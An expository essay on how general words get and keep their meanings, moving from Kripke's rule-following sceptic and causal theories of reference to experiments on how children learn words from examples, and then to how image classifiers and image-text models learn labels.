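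A person can more easily be wrong about cats than about "S". A woman living alone who calls an animal a cat can later discover that she was mistaken by examining its claws and teeth, or by seeing whether it breeds with her cats. But the meaning of her word might also change without her noticing. Pears raises this possibility in *Man as the Measure* about Robinson Crusoe talking to himself on his island. If Crusoe gradually began to use "goat" for a different animal, a visitor might learn this from his journal. It is harder to say what fact about his earlier use made the later use a mistake.

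### Plus and quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke presents an argument, inspired by Wittgenstein, that there is no such fact. Suppose that someone who has never added a number as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic tells him that the answer should be 5, because by "plus" he has always meant "quus". Douglas (2018), in *The Qua-Problem and Meaning Scepticism*, gives the definition:

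*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57;
*x* quus *y* = 5 otherwise.

The sceptic agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125 and disputes only what the man meant by the word. Verheggen explains in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40* that the man has given himself only a finite number of examples, all of which fit both functions.

The same doubt arises for a general word. *Kripkenstein on Meaning* describes a rival to "table", the word "tabair", which applies to chairs at the foot of the Eiffel Tower and to tables everywhere else. Suppose a man visits the tower for the first time and sees a table at its foot. Everything he called a "table" before this visit was also a tabair.

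Goodman's "grue" raised a similar difficulty about what a learner can conclude from examples. Kripke's sceptic, however, grants that a speaker knows everything about his own past, including every thought he ever had, and asks which of these facts made his word mean "table".

An obvious candidate is the man's disposition to call the object at the tower a table. Kripke rejects dispositions partly because people are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who regularly mistakes foxes for cats at dusk is disposed to call them "cats", but this does not make them cats. Dispositions are also finite, since nobody lives long enough to add two numbers with a trillion trillion digits.

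The sceptic can raise the same problem for Kripke's own account of "gold", in which the baptiser uses the word for whatever is the same substance as her nuggets instead of deciding case by case. She has applied the words "same substance" only a finite number of times, so the sceptic can suggest that "same substance as these nuggets" was always true of gold from north of the equator and silver from south of it. If she has handled only northern metal, her past use fits this interpretation too, and keeping the nuggets in a vault does not rule it out.

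Lewis's view that more natural properties are better candidates for meanings offers an answer, since the mixture of northern gold and southern silver is very unnatural. Kripke had dismissed a simpler version of this idea, that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis about what the man meant. He objected that simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses only if there is a fact about what the man meant. But for Lewis, naturalness partly determines what that fact is.

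### Whether causes can answer the sceptic

Kripke did not consider a causal answer, although his earlier work had inspired the causal theory of reference. Colin McGinn and Penelope Maddy both proposed one in 1984. As Douglas reports, McGinn pointed out that the causal chain leading to his present use of "tigers" contains no aardvarks.

This answers the suggestion that "tigers" means aardvarks, but tigers born next year are not in the chain either. The word applies to them because they are of the same kind as the tigers in the chain, and the sceptic can ask again what "same kind" means. Causal accounts therefore seem better suited to proper names than to general words, since a proper name only has to refer to the individual at the start of the chain.

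In 2006 Martin Kusch argued that the answer fails even for names. His sceptic suggests that "Kripke" refers to "Kripnam", who is Kripke until 2006 and Putnam afterwards. McGinn could reply that Putnam had no causal role in Kripke's baptism. But because of the qua problem, the baptiser must also think of what she is naming as a whole individual, not a stage of one. The sceptic can then claim that by "individual" she meant "quindividual", a word for things made up of stages of two people. If the causal theorist leaves the baptiser's thought out of the account, the qua problem returns. Kusch considered Maddy's attempt to replace such thoughts with events in the brain, but objected that she does not say how those events relate to mental states.

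Douglas replies that the baptiser's words also have a history. Other speakers accept some uses of a word and reject others, and this influences how people talk. Douglas argues that what they accept depends on the word's causal history. If Sam's parents had named him "Bob", for example, people would now accept "Bob" and not "Sam". In the same way, the history of "individual" has left people unwilling to apply it to something that is first Kripke and then Putnam. The baptiser learned the word under these conditions, so Douglas thinks the sceptic can no longer exploit her description.

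This explains why nobody would accept "quindividual" as a meaning of "individual", but it does not identify the fact the sceptic asked for. So far, people have accepted or rejected only a finite number of uses. If we add the uses they *would* accept, we are appealing to dispositions again, and a whole village can be disposed to mistake foxes for cats at dusk. Douglas does not claim that the conditions for accepting "individual" entail that the word has a certain meaning.

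Wright (1984) accepts that the community ultimately does no better than a private speaker with regard to objective meaning. This also limits the "sceptical solution" in Kripke's book, which describes when people may say that someone means something, rather than identifying a fact that makes this true. In the example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, we can judge that a woman means green by "green" if her use agrees with ours in enough cases. That gives a child a standard to meet, but it does not explain how everybody in 1750 could have been wrong to call XYZ "water".

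If the sceptic is right, however, the same doubt applies to the words in a verbal definition, so the argument is not an objection to ostensive definition in particular. Even if the argument fails, something must still connect the grandson's word with his grandmother's.

### Borrowing a word's reference

Kripke uses a chain of speakers to explain how later uses of a proper name are connected to the original naming. Parents name a baby and talk about him to their friends, who talk to other people. Someone at the far end of such a chain can refer to the physicist Richard Feynman without being able to tell him apart from Murray Gell-Mann. Philosophers call this reference borrowing, because the speaker refers to Feynman with a name picked up from others.

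Unlike the diarist, who had only his memory to rely on, the speaker need not remember where he got the name. He may have learned "Cicero" from people talking about the Roman orator but later think he learned it from Jones, who uses it for a German spy. In Kripke's view he still refers to the orator, because reference depends on the actual chain by which the name reached him, not on his memory of it.

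The chain continues only if each person who picks up the name intends to use it with the same reference as the person he heard it from. In Kripke's example, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark does not meet this condition. Raatikainen stresses that a speaker needs this intention when he learns the name, not every time he uses it. He suspects that even this requirement is too strong, and that it may be enough that the speaker has not decided to use the name in a new way.

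Devitt (1998) explains in *Reference* that the same account works for kind words. People who were present when someone named a kind can lend the word's reference to others who know little about the kind. So if the creature in the barn is a polecat, the grandson is wrong to call it a cat, even if everyone with him would call it one too. The word he borrowed refers to a different kind.

People also rely on other living speakers to keep a word's meaning fixed. Putnam said that he could not tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two trees were exactly the same. Yet when he said "elm", the word applied to elms, not beeches. He explained this by a "division of linguistic labor". People who wear gold rings, sell them, or test whether they are gold all need the word "gold", but only the testers need a reliable way to recognize gold. Putnam compared such words to a steamship, which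 takes several people to operate, rather than a hammer, which one person can use alone.

He did not think every word works this way. "Chair" has no experts, and neither did "water" before the rise of chemistry. But he hypothesized that every linguistic community has some words that depend on experts, and suggested testing this on societies with little division of labour.

Living experts can use a word differently from past speakers. Suppose all the botanists on an island die, and their successors learn from a book with two labels switched, so that they call beeches "elms". They are misusing the word if the chain of past speakers fixes its meaning, but using it correctly if the island's current experts do. The islanders never intended to change the word's meaning, so Kripke's condition gives them no reason to stop at the new botanists rather than go back to the old ones.

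### Madagascar

Gareth Evans argued in "The Causal Theory of Names" (1973) that words change their reference in this way. Michaelson (2022), in *The Vagaries of Reference*, gives a slightly simplified version of Evans's best-known example. The name "Madagascar" originally referred to part of the African mainland. Marco Polo heard it from sailors and intended to use it as they did, but he came to believe that it named an island. European mapmakers who relied on him drew a large island labelled "Madagascar" off the east coast of Africa. Around 1500 the Portuguese captain Diogo Dias came across an island there. In Michaelson's version Dias called it "Madagascar" at once, but he actually first named it Saint Lawrence. Burgess (2014), in *Madagascar revisited*, places the decisive change in the sixteenth century.

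Everyone in the story intended to keep the old reference, and the chain leads back to the mainland. Yet someone who now says that lemurs live in Madagascar is talking about the island. So a word's reference can change even when every speaker intends to preserve it.

Kripke replied that people's present intention to talk about the island overrides the distant link to the mainland, because names are for communicating with other people. Noonan, in *The Problem of Reference Change*, describes how Kripke developed this reply in a 1974 discussion. A man sees Jones raking leaves, takes him for Smith and says "Smith is raking leaves". In one sense he is talking about Jones, but "Smith" is still Smith's name, and he will take the remark back when he learns of his mistake. But if a whole community habitually makes such a mistake, the name can come to stand for the other person.

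The British philosopher Michael Dummett objected that if a name keeps its reference only when people *succeed* in preserving it, the theory is true but hardly informative. His own example is closer to a general word. "Tarock" was once the German name of a game played with the tarot pack. Austrians still play that game, but in Germany the word now names a different card game. Dummett suggested that this change may have been inadvertent too.

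Santambrogio (2014), in *Did Madagascar undergo a change in referent?*, argues that people created a new name rather than changing the reference of the old one. On this view, the old name still refers to the mainland, which preserves the principle that a baptism is permanent. But we still need to know when people who think they are using an old word have started a new one.

Evans concluded that a word keeps its meaning only if whatever gave it that meaning continues to operate. In his theory, a name refers to the main source of the information people associate with it. For example, suppose a young man nicknamed "Turnip" leaves his village, and many years later the older villagers mistake a newly arrived hermit for him. They would stop calling the hermit "Turnip" if they learned the truth. After they die, their children may know "Turnip" only as the hermit's name, and it then refers to him.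 Noonan objects that Evans explains what makes a source the main one only by how people would react to learning the truth, so his theory is hard to distinguish from a descriptivism that includes causal descriptions.

### Repeated groundings

Michael Devitt accepted that a meaning has to be maintained, but kept the causal theory. He argued that a baptism is only the first of many groundings. Whenever people perceive a name's bearer and apply the name to it, they ground the name again, so most names are "multiply grounded". This explains another of Evans's cases, in which a mother names her baby Jack and shortly afterwards someone accidentally swaps him with another baby. The man everyone later knows as Jack was not the baby she named, but the name refers to him because people have applied it to him thousands of times since.

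A mistake can therefore be a grounding. Devitt mentions people who see a muddy zebra and think "horse". If they say so, they apply the word to a zebra while perceiving it. Such mistakes do not normally change the word's reference, because they are rare compared with correct uses and people correct many of them. The reference may change if people keep making the same mistake and nobody notices.

Raatikainen describes such a case for "water", in which aliens secretly replace all the H₂O on Earth with XYZ overnight. The next morning a woman fills a glass and says "this is water". She is wrong, because almost all the groundings of her word are in H₂O. But she has now also grounded it in XYZ, as everyone else does that day and every day afterwards. Raatikainen thinks these repeated groundings would sooner or later make "water" refer to XYZ.

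How long this takes depends on how much the old groundings count. Suppose people had grounded "water" at a steady rate for 1,000 years before the aliens came. If all groundings count equally, the share of XYZ after *t* years is *t*/(1,000 + *t*), which is 9 per cent after a century and reaches half after 1,000 years. If each grounding instead loses half its weight every 20 years, the share of XYZ is very nearly 1 − 2^(−*t*/20), which reaches half after 20 years and 97 per cent after a century. So a great-granddaughter who fills a glass 100 years later and says "this is water" is probably wrong on the first assumption and right on the second.

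Michaelson criticises Devitt's theory for relying on a complicated voting scheme of this kind. Names become unstable if old uses lose their weight quickly, but if they lose it slowly, Dias's crew could have lived on the island for months and still been saying false things about the mainland whenever they used the name. Devitt allows for a period in which the reference is indeterminate, which seems reasonable for a gradual change, but we still can't tell from the theory when that period begins or ends.

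If the aliens replace only half the lakes, people keep grounding "water" in both liquids, and the word can come to apply to both, just as "jade" applies to two different minerals.

On the view Michaelson prefers, Dias either made a mistake or began a new use of the name when he first called the island "Madagascar", depending on whether other people went on using it that way. Michaelson compares this to Louis Armstrong's improvised vocals on "Heebie Jeebies", which counted as the first scat singing only because a style developed from them. He defends the view for names and leaves open whether it is also true of words for kinds. If we apply it to "water", the woman with the glass may have begun a new use on the first morning, and we need no weights to explain how. But then what her word refers to depends partly on people who are not yet born. Michaelson also admits that his theory does not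 explain when the old use ends.

On Devitt's theory, the first pointing is one grounding among others. When the grandmother named the cat, the word's reference depended entirely on her pointing, because there were no other groundings. After 9,999 more, hers is one of 10,000. It still matters historically, because her neighbours would not have called their own animals "cats" if she had not started the practice. But if they had all applied the word to polecats from the beginning, "cat" would have come to refer to polecats, even though she first used it for a cat.

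People can choose to give the original sample more weight. Zoologists attach a species' name to a type specimen, usually one preserved animal, so that they can check what the name applies to. In the 1880s the palaeontologist Edward Drinker Cope named the dinosaur *Coelophysis* from broken bones found in New Mexico. In 1947 an expedition discovered many complete skeletons at Ghost Ranch, in the same state, and palaeontologists called these *Coelophysis* too. Some later argued that Cope's bones were too fragmentary to show that they came from the same kind of animal, and proposed another name for the skeletons. In 1996 the International Commission on Zoological Nomenclature made one of the Ghost Ranch skeletons the type specimen in place of Cope's bones, so that palaeontologists could keep using the name for the Ghost Ranch animals.

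## Teaching a child a general word by pointing

A child learning "cat" only has to learn to apply the word to the same animals as the adults around her, who already use it. But when her father points at a tabby and says "cat", she still has to work out that the word isn't the animal's own name, or a word for its stripes or for mammals in general. Wittgenstein thought that a learner needs some preparation to understand such a definition, and Quine thought she needs inborn standards of similarity. Psychologists have tested what children guess, usually by showing them an object, giving it an invented name such as "fep" or "dax", and asking which other things have that name.

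### Poodles, bones and trays

In 1984 Ellen Markman and Jean Hutchinson gave 3-year-olds a new word for something familiar, such as a German shepherd. As Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) report in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, the children were more likely to apply the word to a poodle than to a bone. Young children often group things that go together in daily life, like a dog and its bone, and they did so much more often when the experimenters asked for "another one" without using a new word. Hearing a name seems to have made them look for something of the same kind.

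Markman (1990), in *Constraints Children Place on Word Meanings*, calls this the taxonomic assumption and describes two more that children make. The whole object assumption is that a new word labels a whole object rather than its parts, material or other properties. The mutual exclusivity assumption is that each object has only one label.

Markman and Gwyn Wachtel tested both in 1988. If 3-year-olds had no name for an object, they took a new word to mean the whole object rather than a conspicuous part. If they already knew a name for the object, they were more likely to take the new word for the part. Mutual exclusivity also helps a child choose between objects. If she sees a spoon and a garlic press and somebody asks for "the dax", she can hand over the garlic press, because she already has a name for the spoon.

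Children cannot follow mutual exclusivity strictly, because a child who refused to give anything a second label could not learn to call the same animal a Dalmatian, a dog and an animal. Some psychologists think that children are reasoning about the speaker, who would have said "spoon" if she had wanted the spoon. Frank, Goodman and Tenenbaum (2008) built a model in which the learner works out what speakers are trying to talk about while learning what their words mean. The model predicts that children will choose the garlic press, although it has no built-in rule of one label per object.

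Contrast with a familiar word can also direct a child to a colour, which Wittgenstein thought especially hard to point at. In a 1978 study, Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett showed children a blue tray and an olive-green one. An adult said, "Bring me the chromium tray, not the blue one, the chromium one." Because they already knew "blue" and "tray", many children worked out from one or two such requests that "chromium" meant the olive colour, and about half remembered something of this about five weeks later.

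The experiments with conspicuous parts show that children don't take "rabbit" to mean only the ears, but the results cannot rule out Quine's odder translations, such as "undetached rabbit part".

### Shape and substance

To apply a new word to other objects, a child must also know which resemblances count. Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones studied this in 1988, in an experiment that Scientific American describes. They showed each child a wooden toy called a "dax", then seven other toys. Some had the same shape but were larger or smaller, some were the same size but made of cloth or sponge, and some matched the dax in size and texture but not in shape. They asked of each toy, "Is this a dax?", or held up two and asked which was a dax. Two-year-olds preferred toys of the same shape to those that matched in size, texture or colour.

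Shape helps a child learn what "cup" and "chair" mean, but not what "water" means, because water takes the shape of its container. *Ontological Constraints on 2-Year-Olds' Induction of Word Meanings* proposes that when an adult names a solid object, children first guess that the word means that kind of object, but when she names something like mud or sand, they guess that it means the substance. If so, a 2-year-old looking at a puddle can infer what Putnam's speaker conveyed with the marker "liquid", even without knowing that word.

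Shape is still only a clue to what adults mean. Pyrite and gold can both come in lumps, and a 2-year-old would call a reptile with a tiger's outline a tiger. A child who goes by shape will agree with adults about most of the things she meets, and they can correct her about the rest.

### Where the speaker is looking

A child may be looking at the wrong thing when she hears a new word. In experiments that Dare Baldwin published in 1991 and later, an adult looked into a bucket and named the object inside while the child was looking at a different toy. By 18 months, children followed the adult's gaze and attached the word to the object in the bucket. A child who linked the word with whatever she was looking at when she heard it would have got it wrong.

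Slightly older children can use a speaker's reactions too. In 1994 Michael Tomasello and Michelle Barton had an adult announce "Let's glip the doll", perform one action and exclaim "Oops!", then perform another and say "There!" The children took "glip" to mean the second action.

Children in the bucket case may work out what the speaker means to name, though some psychologists prefer a simpler explanation. The University of Iowa's *UI study finds that spatial consistency helps tots learn words* describes research by Larissa Samuelson and colleagues, who suggest that children use location to connect a name with an object they can't see. If one toy has always been on the left, and the adult says the word while attending to the left, a child can link the two through the place. On either explanation, the adult's looking and pointing help the child find the right object but don't tell her whether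 the word covers its whole kind.

### Three Dalmatians

Xu and Tenenbaum's own theory concerns this further problem. Suppose somebody points at a Dalmatian and says "fep". The word could mean "Dalmatian", "dog" or "animal". If the speaker then points at two more Dalmatians and says "fep" each time, all three meanings remain possible, but most people would now suspect that the word means "Dalmatian", because if it meant "dog", it would be a strange coincidence that all three examples were Dalmatians.

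The theory treats the learner as someone who weighs hypotheses by Bayes' rule. The probability of a meaning *h*, given the examples *X*, is proportional to how plausible *h* was beforehand multiplied by how likely these examples would be if *h* were correct:

*p*(*h* | *X*) ∝ *p*(*h*) × *p*(*X* | *h*)

If the speaker picks her *n* examples at random from everything the word applies to, then

*p*(*X* | *h*) = (1 / size of *h*)ⁿ

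provided that *h* covers all the examples, and 0 if it does not. Xu and Tenenbaum call this the size principle. A narrow meaning gives each example a higher probability than a broad one does, and the advantage multiplies with every further example.

Suppose a world has 1,000 animals, of which 100 are dogs, and 10 of those dogs are Dalmatians. The learner initially considers "dog" 20 times as plausible a meaning as either "Dalmatian" or "animal", because people use such middle-sized categories most. The table shows each meaning's starting weight multiplied by the probability of the examples under that meaning.

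| Meaning of "fep" | Starting weight | After one Dalmatian | After three Dalmatians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalmatian | 1 | 1 × 1/10 = 0.1 | 1 × (1/10)³ = 0.001 |
| Dog | 20 | 20 × 1/100 = 0.2 | 20 × (1/100)³ = 0.00002 |
| Animal | 1 | 1 × 1/1,000 = 0.001 | 1 × (1/1,000)³ = 0.000000001 |

After one Dalmatian is called a "fep", the word is twice as likely to mean "dog" as "Dalmatian". After two, "Dalmatian" is 5 times as likely as "dog", and after three it is 50 times as likely. To decide whether a poodle is a fep, the learner adds up the probabilities of all the meanings that include poodles, which gives about 67 per cent after one Dalmatian and 2 per cent after three. If the three examples are a Dalmatian, a terrier and a mutt, "Dalmatian" is ruled out, and "dog" is 20,000 times as likely as "animal".

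Examples can therefore narrow a word's meaning even when they contradict none of the candidates. Another example of the same type makes no difference to a learner who only crosses out the rules that fail, as in the earlier calculation with small, furry animals. A learner who uses the size principle still has to prefer some groupings from the start, because otherwise, as Xu and Tenenbaum point out, the principle would always favour the set containing just the examples.

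They tested the theory on 22 students and two groups of thirty-six 3- and 4-year-olds. They asked participants to help Mr Frog, a puppet who "speaks a different language", find more of his feps. The students saw photographs and the children toys. The table gives the results for the students and the second group of children. It uses dogs as the example, but the figures are averages over animals, vegetables and vehicles, and these children saw terriers instead of Dalmatians.

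| Examples of a "fep" | Students who accepted other dogs | Students who accepted other animals | Children who accepted other dogs | Children who accepted other animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Dalmatian | 76% | 9% | 40% | 17% |
| Three Dalmatians | 16% | 1% | 6% | 0% |
| Three different dogs | 91% | 4% | 75% | 8% |
| Three different animals | 91% | 87% | 88% | 62% |

The experimenter named the single toy three times so that both groups heard the word equally often. Children shown the single toy still accepted other dogs far more often than children who heard three toys named once each, so the difference came from the number of examples.

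After a single example, the adults favoured "dog" much more strongly than the children did. Callanan, Repp and colleagues (1994), in *Children's Hypotheses About Word Meanings*, also found that 3- and 4-year-olds generally preferred such middle-sized categories only where they could translate the new word into a familiar one. Adults may therefore have learned to guess "dog" through long experience with words. If so, it is risky to assume that a small child shares this preference and use it to explain how she settles on the right level.

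The calculation also depends on whether the learner thinks someone who knows the word chose what to point at. Suppose a child likes spots, picks out three Dalmatians herself and hears that each is a fep. She would have picked them whatever the word meant, so they are no evidence against "dog", and the odds stay at 20 to 1. In a separate study, Xu and Tenenbaum found that people generalised more broadly when they had chosen the examples themselves.

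### Showing the examples one at a time

Xu and Tenenbaum's participants could see all three Dalmatians together. Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Words*, suspected that people narrowed the word's meaning because they compared the dogs side by side, which drew attention to details such as spots. They repeated the experiment with 58 adults. When all the examples were visible together, participants chose 48 per cent of the other members of the middle-sized category after one example and 11 per cent after three. When the three examples appeared one at a time, for a second each, the result reversed, with 31 per cent after one example and 53 per cent after three. Even six examples in succession did not narrow people's choices, although by the size principle six should have had a far stronger effect than three.

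In *Still Suspicious* (2018), Lewis and Frank traced most of the disagreement to the order of the questions. They ran 12 experiments, each with 50 people recruited online, and reproduced both earlier results. When people answered the one-example questions first, three examples strongly narrowed their choices, even if the pictures appeared one at a time. When people answered the three-example questions first, as in Spencer and colleagues' main experiments, the effect disappeared or slightly reversed.

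Lewis and Frank suggest that someone who has just seen three Dalmatians treats the next one as a fourth example, and so interprets its name narrowly. This fits their finding that the order mainly changed the answers to the one-example questions. However, the effect was the same when the later Dalmatian had a different name, which is odd because three Dalmatians called "feps" are no evidence about the meaning of "wug".

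Caplan (2025), in *Word learning as category formation*, reanalysed their data and found that Spencer and colleagues had been partly right. He used only the first block of questions each person answered, and found that people chose more narrowly when they saw more examples and more broadly when they saw the examples one at a time. The two effects were independent, and the size principle explains only the first.

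Caplan explains both with a model in which the learner builds one meaning from the features she notices, without comparing a list of possible meanings. If she sees three Dalmatians together, she notices their spots repeatedly and includes spots in the meaning. If she sees them one at a time, she may form the meaning "dog" from the first, and the next two give her no reason to change it. So people can behave as the Bayesian calculation predicts without carrying out anything like it.

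All these later experiments tested adults. In Xu and Tenenbaum's studies, each child saw either only single examples or only sets of three, so the order effect that Lewis and Frank found cannot explain the children's results. We still don't know whether children would also narrow a word's meaning if they saw one Dalmatian on Monday and another on Thursday.

### Watching parents with the sound off

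An experimenter makes sure the child is looking at the right toy, but parents mostly just talk, often about things that are not there. In *Human Simulations of Vocabulary Learning*, Gillette, Gleitman and colleagues (1998) measured how much an ordinary scene reveals about a word. They filmed mothers playing with toddlers aged 18 to 24 months, removed the sound, and added a beep wherever the mother had said a certain word. For each of the 24 nouns and 24 verbs the mothers had used most, adults watched six such moments and tried to guess the word.

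The adults did much better with nouns than with verbs, just as small children learn mostly nouns at first. Not yet understanding what verbs stand for could explain the children's pattern, but the adults did understand, so the difference must have come from what they could see in the scenes. For example, when John gives Mary a hat, Mary also gets a hat from John, so a learner who sees every such event still can't tell "give" from "get". The adults identified more verbs when the experimenters also told them which nouns were in the sentence or showed them its grammatical structure.

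Even with such common words, most guesses were wrong in a later study by Snedeker, Gleitman and Brent (1999), *The Successes and Failures of Word-to-World Mapping*. Overall accuracy was about 15 per cent, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2022).

Medina, Snedeker and colleagues (2011), in *How words can and cannot be learned by observation*, looked at how much individual scenes differ. They showed 37 adults a selection from 288 40-second clips of parents with infants aged 12 to 15 months. At least half the viewers guessed the word in only 7 per cent of the clips, and fewer than a third guessed it in 90 per cent. These informative clips were all of nouns for whole objects, such as "ball" and "horse", but even for nouns of that type, uninformative clips outnumbered informative ones by about five to one. Twelve children aged 3 to 5 watched a shorter version. They were right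 53 per cent of the time on the clips that adults found informative and 22 per cent of the time on the others.

These figures probably make children's task look harder than it is, because the camera stood to one side. *Seeking Meaning* (2025) points out that recordings from head-mounted cameras look very different. A toddler holding a ball close to her face sees little else. Such cameras don't show what a child attends to, but *Selective Attention in Early Word Learning* (2025) describes a study that tracked infants' eyes during play. When the infants heard an object's name, they settled on one of the many toys in view rather than looking around at them. That reduces the number of objects a child has to consider, though she can settle on the wrong one.

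### Combining several scenes

A child who cannot work out what a word means from one scene may manage it from several. Suppose she hears "bosa" and "manu" while looking at a ball and a shoe, and later hears "bosa" and "colat" while looking at a ball and a dog. The ball is the only thing present both times, so it is probably the bosa.

Linda Smith and Chen Yu tested this on 12- and 14-month-olds in 2008. On each trial, an infant saw two objects and heard two invented words, with nothing to show which word went with which object. After 30 trials, which took less than four minutes, the infants tended to look longer at the right object when they heard its name. Adults can manage more words and objects at once. In *Detailed Behavioral Analysis as a Window Into Cross-Situational Word Learning* (2012), Suanda and Namy repeated an earlier experiment of this type and found that how often words and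 objects had appeared together affected both what people learned and which mistakes they made.

Medina and colleagues doubt that children learn many words this way at home. Laboratory experiments use a few pictures on a blank background, with the same picture of a dog every time. At home, hundreds of things may be in view, different dogs do different things, and people talk about dogs when none is there.

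They therefore gave other adults five muted clips for each of 12 words, mixed together and marked with invented words instead of beeps. Participants who saw an informative clip first guessed 66 per cent of the words correctly from it, and 41 per cent after the fifth clip. Those who saw it third or fifth ended up with fewer correct answers, and those who saw only uninformative clips did not improve at all. If people had stored several candidates for each word and compared them across clips, the order of the clips should not have affected their final answers. Medina and colleagues conclude that learners make a single guess, keep it until something contradicts it, and then start again without remembering the alternatives.

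The two sets of results are compatible if infants can keep track of two candidates but nobody can keep track of hundreds. A child might then learn "ball" from the few moments when her father plainly means the ball, and ignore the other times he says it. Trueswell and colleagues (2016) argue that learning from what a child can see is only the earliest step. It gives her a small set of nouns for whole objects, which she can use to begin working out the grammar of sentences. She then uses the grammar to learn other words.

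Parents need not deliberately teach even these first nouns. Medina and colleagues note that few words are taught systematically, even in middle-class homes full of picture books. In the 1980s, the anthropologists Elinor Ochs and Bambi Schieffelin reported that Kaluli mothers in Papua New Guinea did not play naming games with their babies, whom they considered unable to understand. Kaluli children still learned to talk. They could hear other people ask for things and see what those people got, and experiments in the United States have shown that 2-year-olds can learn a new word from a conversation between two adults. Pointing is therefore a convenient way to show a child what a word applies to, but the child can also learn this by watching people use the word.

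### Where the expectations come from

Three-year-olds expect a new word for an unfamiliar object to apply to the whole object and to others of its kind. This expectation is enough to stop the regress that Williams found in ostensive definition, because the child herself supplies something like the sortal. Wittgenstein could agree, since he asked only that the learner be able to do something with a name, but his account of training leaves out how much the child contributes.

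It is harder to settle whether she was born with these expectations, because a 3-year-old already knows hundreds of words. Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues discuss how to test the claim that children know "at the start" which objects share a name, for example by comparing children of different ages or vocabularies. One study followed eight children from about 17 months, when each could say fewer than 25 nouns, and tested them every three weeks. According to Nursery World's *Shape and the first hundred nouns*, they came to rely on shape in the tests as they learned more nouns. Children may notice that cups are shaped like other cups, and balls like other balls, and then expect the next word to work the same way. But the sample is very small, and growing attention to shape could instead have helped the children learn the nouns. If the preference does come from early words, it cannot explain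 how they learned their first 25 nouns.

The Bayesian theory does not settle the question either, because its learner chooses among categories she already has. Xu and Tenenbaum reconstructed these categories from adults' judgements of similarity. Like the child Augustine describes, the learner has the concepts and lacks only the words for them. Caplan's learner forms the category when she hears the word, but she builds it from features she can already pick out. Neither model explains where the categories or features come from.

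Xu and Tenenbaum say that their theory covers only which things a child applies a word to. A child may learn "gold" from three gold rings and then apply it to brass curtain rings. Her guess is wrong because the word she borrowed from her parents still refers to gold. Her expectations help her learn what the word already means, but they did not give it that meaning.

Children's guesses can still affect what a word means in the long run. If a whole generation took "gold" to cover brass and nobody corrected them, the word would eventually apply to both metals, by the same process that made "Madagascar" the name of an island. A word whose meaning matches what children naturally guess is less likely to change this way, since each generation will tend to learn it correctly from a few examples.

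## Teaching a machine a general word with labelled examples

A computer program that learns "cat" from photographs has none of a 3-year-old's expectations about new words unless its designers supply them through the examples they choose or the way they build the program.

### Learning from labelled photographs

A classifier is a program that picks a label for each input from a fixed list. To train one on images, engineers collect thousands of photographs, and people give each a label such as "cat", "dog" or "truck". The classifier is usually a neural network, a long series of simple calculations that depend on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels enters the network as a list of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel.

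From these numbers, the network calculates a probability for every label on the list. Its weights are random at first, so if the list has ten labels, a photograph of a cat may get a probability of about 0.1 for "cat". The training procedure measures the error by a quantity called the loss:

loss = −log(probability of the correct label)

A probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3, while 0.9 gives a loss of 0.1. The procedure calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this with more photographs. After many rounds, the network gives "cat" a high probability for nearly all the training photographs of cats. The designers hope it will do the same for new ones.

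The labelled photographs are the sample, and labelling a photograph corresponds to pointing. A label is less precise than a finger because it applies to the whole picture, including the mat and the wall behind the cat. Nobody tells the network that "cat" is a word for a kind of animal, so something else must take the place of a sortal.

The list of labels rules out many possible meanings for each word. CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small photographs, has ten labels, including "cat", "dog", "frog" and "truck". The list does not include "tabby" or "mammal", so the network never has to choose between them and "cat". Each photograph has exactly one label and the network's probabilities add up to 1, which builds in the mutual exclusivity assumption that Markman found in children. The other nine labels also provide examples of things "cat" must not cover, such as dogs. But if someone shows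 the trained classifier a lion, it still has to pick one of the ten labels, and nothing in its training determines whether "cat" would be correct.

Engineers also build in some of the preferences among groupings that every learner needs. In a convolutional network, a common type for images, the same small calculation runs over every part of the picture, so an ear produces much the same result wherever it appears. Engineers also crop and mirror the photographs at random while keeping the labels, which trains the network to give an object the same label regardless of its position or the direction it faces.

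Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, calls training with labels "an ostensive approach par excellence". He argues that it puts the machine in the position of Quine's linguist trying to translate "gavagai". He extends the comparison to programs that sort unlabelled data, because people choose data whose groupings will make sense to them. The comparison suits labelled photographs well but is strained for unlabelled data, because nobody attaches a word to anything in that case.

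A classifier has an easier task than the linguist because it never has to count. A photograph of one rabbit and a photograph of ten both get the label "rabbit". Even a perfect classifier would therefore not show whether "rabbit" is true of rabbits or of their undetached parts. Engineers come closer to settling this when they draw a box around each animal and label the box, because the boxes show where one rabbit ends and the next begins.

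### Learning from captions

Image-text models learn from pictures paired with sentences and need no fixed list of labels. Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, describe the usual method. One network turns a picture into a vector (a list of several hundred numbers), and a second turns a sentence into a vector of the same length. Training adjusts the networks so that the vectors of a picture and its own sentence become more similar and those of mismatched pairs less similar.

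For a batch of *N* pairs, let **v**ᵢ be the vector of picture *i* and **u**ⱼ the vector of sentence *j*. The loss for picture *i* is

loss = −log [ exp(**v**ᵢ·**u**ᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(**v**ᵢ·**u**ⱼ / τ) ]

where **v**·**u** measures how similar two vectors are, the sum runs over all *N* sentences, and τ is a constant, which Vong and Lake set to 0.07. Suppose a batch contains three pairs. If a picture of a cat has the same similarity to all three sentences, the fraction in brackets is 1/3 and the loss is 1.10. If its similarity is 0.5 to its own sentence and 0.3 to each of the others, the fraction is 0.90 and the loss falls to 0.11. The procedure also calculates a corresponding loss for each sentence.

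To classify a new picture, a user writes several phrases, such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", and picks the one whose vector is most similar to the picture's. The user therefore chooses the labels after training rather than before.

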